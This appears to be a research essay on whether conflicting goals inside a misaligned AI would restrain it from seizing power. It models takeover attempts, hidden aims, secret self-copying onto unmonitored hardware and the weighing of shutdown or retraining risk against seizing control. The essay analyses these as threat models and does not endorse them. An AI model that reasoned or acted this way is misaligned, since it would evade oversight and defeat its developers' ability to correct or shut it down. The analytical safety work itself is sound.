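People face a similar problem when they make plans they will later want to break. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about self-command, described people who treat their later selves almost as opponents. A smoker who wants to quit may throw away her cigarettes and ask her friends not to give her any. In one of his examples, patients at a cocaine clinic could write a letter confessing their addiction, perhaps to a medical licensing board, which the clinic would send if a random test found cocaine. A patient could still take the drug, but she would risk a penalty that her earlier self had chosen.

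Drives could use outsiders in this way. A company might agree to stop renting computing time to the AI if the AI broke the agreed division. But the company would have to know about the deal, and an AI with aims its developers never intended may want to keep those aims secret.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie offered an explanation of how people can keep resolutions without outside help. He argued that the value people place on a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that, so they can prefer a small reward that comes soon to a larger one that comes later. For example, if a person divides a reward's size by one plus the number of days until it arrives, 60 today is worth 60 and 100 tomorrow is worth only 50, so the person takes the 60.

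Suppose the same choice will come up on each of the next three days, and the person expects to repeat whatever they do today. Taking the small reward every time is worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125. Waiting every time is worth about 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 = 128, so waiting is better. In Ainslie's account, a resolution is a truce between present and later selves, and each self keeps it because one lapse would make further lapses more likely.

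Two drives, A and B, that take turns controlling an AI could reach a truce like this without rewriting anything. A would respect B's share today because B would otherwise ignore A's share tomorrow. But A might be able to remove B permanently, which a person's present self can't do to a later one.

### Contracts between language-model agents

Experiments with language models give some evidence about promises between AIs. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play a game on a four-by-four board of coloured squares. To enter a square, an agent hands in a chip of that square's colour. Each agent starts with many chips in one colour and none in the other, and earns 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for every chip it has left. The agents can promise to supply chips for some of each other's moves,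 but nothing forces them to keep these promises.

The researchers tested six models on 80 boards, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. On average, the agents failed to keep 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for one of the Qwen models. Some failures happened because an agent had run out of chips.

In another version, the agents first negotiated a contract about particular squares. A judge model turned it into a short program, which transferred the chips automatically and gave a score of zero to any agent that lacked the chips it owed. The pairs' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one agent could reach the corner without help, the weaker agent's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger agent's did not change significantly.

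Contracts in ordinary language worked less well than programmed ones. The judge reread the whole negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the corner in 46% of games with these contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with programmed contracts. The agents often agreed on too few squares to finish, and those with ordinary-language contracts then made fewer of the extra trades they needed. A vague or partial agreement between drives could do similar harm if the drives relied on it and stopped bargaining.

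The broken promises suggest that shared weights do not guarantee trust, since both agents in each pair were the same model. But each agent was instructed to maximise its own score, so the pair were more like two employees than two drives. The models are also weaker than today's best, most of them played each board only once under each set of rules, and no pair met repeatedly. Most importantly, the game's software enforced the contracts, so the experiment is good evidence that enforcement helps but does not address whether drives could create their own enforcer.

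### Would the drives bind themselves in time?

Clifton and colleagues argue that very capable AIs could avoid many conflicts if they could disclose private information and make credible commitments. They also give reasons AIs might fight anyway, mostly to do with timing. Early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee their own disputes. An AI that stops to make itself more transparent may also fall behind its competitors.

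The drives of one AI could plausibly also become able to fight over resources before they can bind themselves to a division. A drive needs no special skill to strengthen itself by behaving well while developers collect training material. Merging two drives and giving each an exact weight would take a much better understanding of neural networks.

Better binding devices can also cause conflict. Suppose A commits to accepting no less than 60% of the pool, and B, before learning of this, commits to accepting no less than half. Both commitments are credible, but no division satisfies both. Clifton and colleagues suggest adding a fallback, such as a further round of bargaining if the first commitments clash. They also warn that more credible commitments could encourage threats, and that devices that would prevent conflict if they were perfect might increase it while they are only partly reliable.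 A shared planner would reduce the danger for drives, because neither could commit without the other's knowledge.

Growth and binding may also depend on each other. Research into safe ways of merging drives or designing successors takes computing time, and an AI with a small pool may not have enough. Its drives would then have to go through some of the growth without a binding device. B has most reason to agree if its power falls only slightly in that period and the AI uses the new resources to find a device before B's power falls further.

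## Would expected infighting deter a misaligned AI from seeking power?

An AI's quickest way to enlarge its pool might be to take resources out of human control, for example by secretly copying itself onto hardware that its developers don't monitor. People would resist this, and if the attempt failed, the developers could retrain the AI or shut it down. So drive B's choice should depend on whether the attempt would work, what share B would get afterwards, and how long B would last under human control.

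### Going rogue and the alternative

An essay by Joe Carlsmith, part of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, offers a framework for this decision. An AI "goes rogue", in his terms, when it seeks or keeps power in problematic ways that nobody intended. He argues that we cannot predict this just from the fact that power would be useful to the AI. We also have to compare its best rogue option with its best alternative, given its chance of success and four features of its motives:

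- ambition: how much it values the power it would get
- inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing
- satisfaction: how good the alternative is by its own standards

Suppose an employee could hack her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with $10 million. She might still decide against it because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, fears getting caught or doesn't want to spend her life on the run.

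Carlsmith treats a single copy of an AI as "coordinated with itself" by default. He says that when several AIs with different values take over together, each should probably expect less power for its own values. The same reasoning can apply to drives within one AI. A drive that expects a small share after a takeover is less motivated to seek one, even if the AI as a whole would gain a lot. Carlsmith also points out that an AI goes rogue successfully only if its later behaviour carries out the plan, which is harder when control passes between drives with different priorities.

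### The declining drive's choice

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that drives A and B each have half of a pool of 1 unit. An attempt to take resources from human control has a 0.1 probability of success. If it succeeds, the pool grows to 12 units. If it fails, neither drive gets anything. An AI that combined its drives in a fixed sum, with every unit equally useful, would try, because the attempt yields 1.2 units on average, more than the 1 unit it already has.

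B's choice depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. As in earlier examples, B's share falls from 0.50 to 0.23 if success raises A's power from 0.5 to 0.8.

| What B expects | Value of trying | Value of not trying | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share stays at 0.50 after success | 0.60 | 0.50 | Agrees |
| Its share falls to 0.23 after success | 0.28 | 0.50 | Refuses |
| Its share falls to 0.23, but developers have a 60% chance of training B away if the AI does not try | 0.28 | 0.20 | Agrees |

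Infighting changes B's decision only when the chance of success is between about 8% and 18%. B agrees above about 8% if its share is stable, but only above about 18% if its share falls. If success were certain, B would get 2.8 units even with the smaller share, far more than it has now. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI that can take over the world very easily can ignore the consequences of failure, so even a weak reason to want power may be enough. Larger prizes also narrow the range. If success multiplied the pool by 1,000, B would agree to an attempt with a chance of success above about 0.2%. But if A would remove B completely after a victory, B's share would be zero, and no prize would be large enough.

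Diminishing returns can deter B even without infighting. If B's value is the square root of what it receives, keeping its half is worth 0.71, while seeking power is worth only 0.24 even if its share would stay the same. B would agree only if the chance of success were above 29%, or above 43% if its share would fall.

The last row of the table shows how the threat of retraining can cancel the effect of infighting. B agrees if the chance that developers will train it away is more than about 45%. *Can the AI afford to wait* describes the trade-off for an AI as a whole, which may fail if it acts before it has enough resources, but may never act if it waits too long. Further training could replace its goal with another, or developers could abandon the model for unrelated reasons. People might not care if one unintelligible goal replaced another, but this would be a disaster by the standards of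 the AI's present goal. Developers could therefore train B away without knowing it existed.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a similar choice over many periods. An AI earns a constant reward each period but faces a fixed chance each period that people will shut it down permanently. It can remove this risk by seizing control, which causes a one-time loss. If the AI values each period 0.99 times as much as the one before, and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, cooperation is worth about 50 periods' reward. Seizing control is worth 99 periods' reward minus the loss, so the AI does it if the loss is less than about 49 periods' reward.

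Saklakov treats the AI as undivided and assumes that the seizure always succeeds. Suppose instead that two drives share the rewards, and call one of them B. B's half of the rewards from cooperation is worth about 25, while 23% of the rewards after a seizure is worth about 23, so B would refuse even a free and certain seizure. If the chance of shutdown is 2%, B's half of the rewards from cooperation is worth only 17, and B agrees to the seizure. In this version, seizing control protects the AI from shutdown but gives it no more resources, so a small change in the risk of shutdown can reverse B's choice.

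### How infighting could restrain the AI

Expected infighting matters most if B has a veto, or if the attempt needs B's cooperation over many steps. An AI that tries to escape its developers' control may have to behave normally in conversations with its developers for months. If B governs the AI during those conversations, A cannot carry out the plan alone.

B could also threaten to spoil the attempt. A expects about 0.92 units from trying and 0.50 from not trying, so it gives up if B can reduce the chance of success from 10% to 5%. But B has little reason to carry out this threat once the attempt is under way. If failure leaves both drives with nothing, B then does better by helping A win and taking 23% of the larger pool. To deter A, B has to act during the planning, while it can still keep what it has.

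A struggle at that stage might attract attention, for example if one drive requested extra hardware and another cancelled the request. If both drives expect developers to investigate and retrain the AI, they have a reason not to begin.

Human oversight may also protect B from A, even if no one planned it that way. B has influence partly because people judge the AI's work, so it might lose some of that influence if the AI escaped their control. Neither drive has to design a binding device if people already limit what each can do. B would give up this protection if it helped A remove the overseers.

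But this protection may not last. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that people can secure good terms from an uncaring AI only while they have leverage over it. Either the AI must need something they supply, or they must be able to impose losses that are large compared with what the AI can produce. He assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable, and defends that assumption. Expected infighting deters B only if taking power would leave B worse off than it would otherwise become. If B expects its share under human control to fall to 0.23, it will agree to an attempt that gives it 0.28.

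### Why conflicting drives might still cooperate

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against the idea that people could stay safe by setting several misaligned AIs against each other. It suggests that powerful parties who dislike each other often cooperate against weaker ones because they can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail. Its example is a tribe that tries to set two colonial powers against each other. Each power considers the tribe's offer, but the powers meet with each other far more often, learn what the tribe is doing and make better counter-offers.

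The post also gives more speculative reasons. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that they could predict each other's choices and cooperate without communicating. They might also plan to build a successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals, which would let them take power first and divide the gains later. People could not join such a deal if they had no way to specify their own values or check the successor's.

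Several of these reasons are stronger for drives in one system. Drives that share a planner don't need hidden messages to negotiate, and shutting down the AI removes them all. People might reward one AI for reporting another, but it is harder to reward a drive separately from its rivals. However, separate AIs can keep their gains and operate on their own hardware, while drives in one AI still compete for control of the same behaviour after a victory, so they may need a more detailed settlement.

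A commenter on the post objects that colonial powers fought each other constantly, and that alliances of necessity tend to end in conflict. The West and the Soviet Union, for example, were in conflict as soon as the Second World War ended. The commenter also thinks AIs that are partly aligned with people would form their own coalition. But the wartime example also shows that allies can win together before they turn on each other. Later conflict deters an alliance only if a party foresees it and expects to lose more from it than from the common threat.

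B might also agree to postpone the division if it thinks a binding device will be available in time. In the example with no retraining risk, B agrees if there is at least a 69% chance that the drives can bind themselves to an even split after taking power. If the drives can merge before they try to take power, B doesn't need to rely on that chance.

Drive A might be able to get drive B's consent by giving it computing time. Suppose the attempt affects only next year's pool, and the drives value both years equally. B expects to lose 0.22 units and A expects to gain 0.42, so both expect to be better off if A gives B between 0.22 and 0.42 units from its share this year. If B's loss recurs every year, A may not have enough computing time to compensate B in advance.

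Infighting can even make an attempt more attractive to the drive that controls it. If B could use the attempt to entrench itself and take 77% of the larger pool, trying would be worth 0.92 to B instead of 0.28. Similarly, in Powell's model of a divided state, a ruling faction may choose war because victory would help it stay in power.

Finally, competition could favour AIs without this restraint. Mohseni also models a population of AIs in which those that keep more resources multiply faster. The population stays aligned with people only if someone reliably punishes the misaligned AIs, as when developers retire one or customers stop using it. By the same reasoning, an AI whose drives block each other might lose ground to one whose drives have merged, unless people penalised the second for taking too much.

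### The theory of war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies political scientists' theory of war to conflict between people and AIs with roughly human-level power. He expects AI to keep gaining power as developers use more data and computing, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AI systems help to improve other AI systems. Humanity would lose relative power and could not rely on AIs to keep today's bargain once they were stronger. It might therefore attack first, or the AIs might strike first because they expected an attack.

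Some bargains would themselves shift power between people and an AI. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI, while gaining the right to improve itself would strengthen it, and even a limited right would shift power somewhat. Goldstein considers compromise on such issues unusually difficult. He also thinks people and AIs would find it hard to limit a war, since many existing limits depend on similarities between the parties. For example, armies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but AIs may not have cities or civilians.

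In Goldstein's analysis, a commitment problem makes conflict between people and AI more likely, but a commitment problem among an AI's drives may make a bid for power less likely. In both cases, a declining party tries to stop a rival from growing stronger. People and drive B could both lose if drive A took over, but their interests coincide only by accident. B would support a takeover that protected its share of the resources, however bad it was for people.

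Goldstein says that his analysis covers a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical ones, or a government of different AIs, and that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents. This may not hold if an agent's drives are also in a strategic game with one another. But he suggests building AIs with many different designs so that they find it harder to coordinate against people. Training one AI to have conflicting drives would be a riskier version of this proposal, because the drives could communicate through a shared planner.

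One of his remedies could also weaken internal deterrence. Limiting the growth of AI capabilities would give people less reason to fear a sudden shift in power, but it might also reduce the shift that B fears from A, making B more willing to cooperate in a bid for power. Because the limits would also make a bid less likely to succeed and reduce what it could gain, they could still discourage an attempt overall.

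### Would an AI want that much power?

Expected infighting can deter an AI from taking power from people only if the AI wants to take it. Thorstad thinks leading arguments have not shown that many AIs would want to. He distinguishes the claim that AIs would pursue some power from *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, his term for the claim that many AIs would pursue goals to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The first claim could be true without the second, just as most people want some money but almost nobody tries to rule the world.

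A misaligned AI may be harmless, like one that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be dangerous in the relevant way, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that this outweighed the harm. Thorstad notes that famous examples of training gone wrong involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that the model understands the problem, but studies of language models' stated preferences give reason to doubt that such answers predict behaviour.

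Thorstad also criticises theorems meant to show that most possible goals favour power. In the best-known one, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. According to the theorem, however rewards are assigned to states, at least as many ways of reshuffling them favour a region with more options as favour one with fewer. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reshufflings favour avoiding it. Saklakov relies on this theorem for his claim that almost any misaligned AI would avoid shutdown.

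Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent also can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to enter it. A sensible agent would presumably treat Dreamland much like being shut down, so we can infer little about what it will do from the number of options. Reshuffling also doesn't describe how training shapes values. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could in principle have had a robber's values, but that doesn't make it likely that she would have.

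These objections weaken the general case that AIs will seek power, but they do not show that training will produce restraint. They also suggest another reason an AI with mixed aims might hold back. If one of its drives is concern for people's welfare, that drive may oppose a takeover because of the harm, whatever share of the resources it would get. In Carlsmith's framework, this is inhibition, whereas the fear of losing out when resources are later divided reduces ambition. Inhibition would remain even if the drives could bind themselves to a fair split, but it could fail if the other drives had enough influence to override it.

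### Would early infighting be safe for people?

Conflict between an AI's drives while it is weak might alert its developers to aims they had not intended. But many forms of conflict themselves take control away from people. One drive could lead the AI to undermine another by manipulating its own training, hiding information or giving a successor goals nobody asked for.

An early fight could also remove the restraint. Suppose A wins and the fight destroys a tenth of the pool. A now has 0.90 units to itself and no rival. Trying to take resources from people is worth 1.08 to A, so A tries. B's victory would have the same effect. People would be safer only if the fight led them to correct the AI, or if the winning drive was less inclined to seek power.

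If infighting only delays an attempt, people might lose a useful warning. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* suggests that a weak AI might try despite poor odds if it expected little from waiting, and that its failure could alert people to the danger. The AI would have more reason to wait if it expected a later AI to create a world that it valued. Suppose the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point a month, and the AI tries as soon as B prefers this to never trying. If B's share is stable, the AI tries after four months, when the chance is 9%. If B's share is falling, the AI tries after 14 months, when the chance is 19%. The delay gives people ten more months to prepare, but makes the attempt about twice as likely to succeed.

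People could use that time to offer the AI a better alternative. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AIs that secretly work against their developers, partly to help prevent takeovers by more dangerous AIs later. Co-author Buck (2025) summarizes the post in *Linkpost* and suggests paying such AIs to reveal their misalignment. He expects an AI that could take over to refuse, but an early one might have no other good options. A comment on the original post adds that AIs with strongly diminishing returns would be very cheap to satisfy.

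In the worked example, developers could make B refuse again by reducing its chance of being trained away to below 45%, from 60%. But B would have to believe them, and they might change their plans. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that people can verifiably complete soon, so that the AI does not have to trust a long-term promise. If developers offer B money or computing time, it goes into the common pool, and A can claim part of it. They would have to offer something that only B values, and they would first have to know what B wants.
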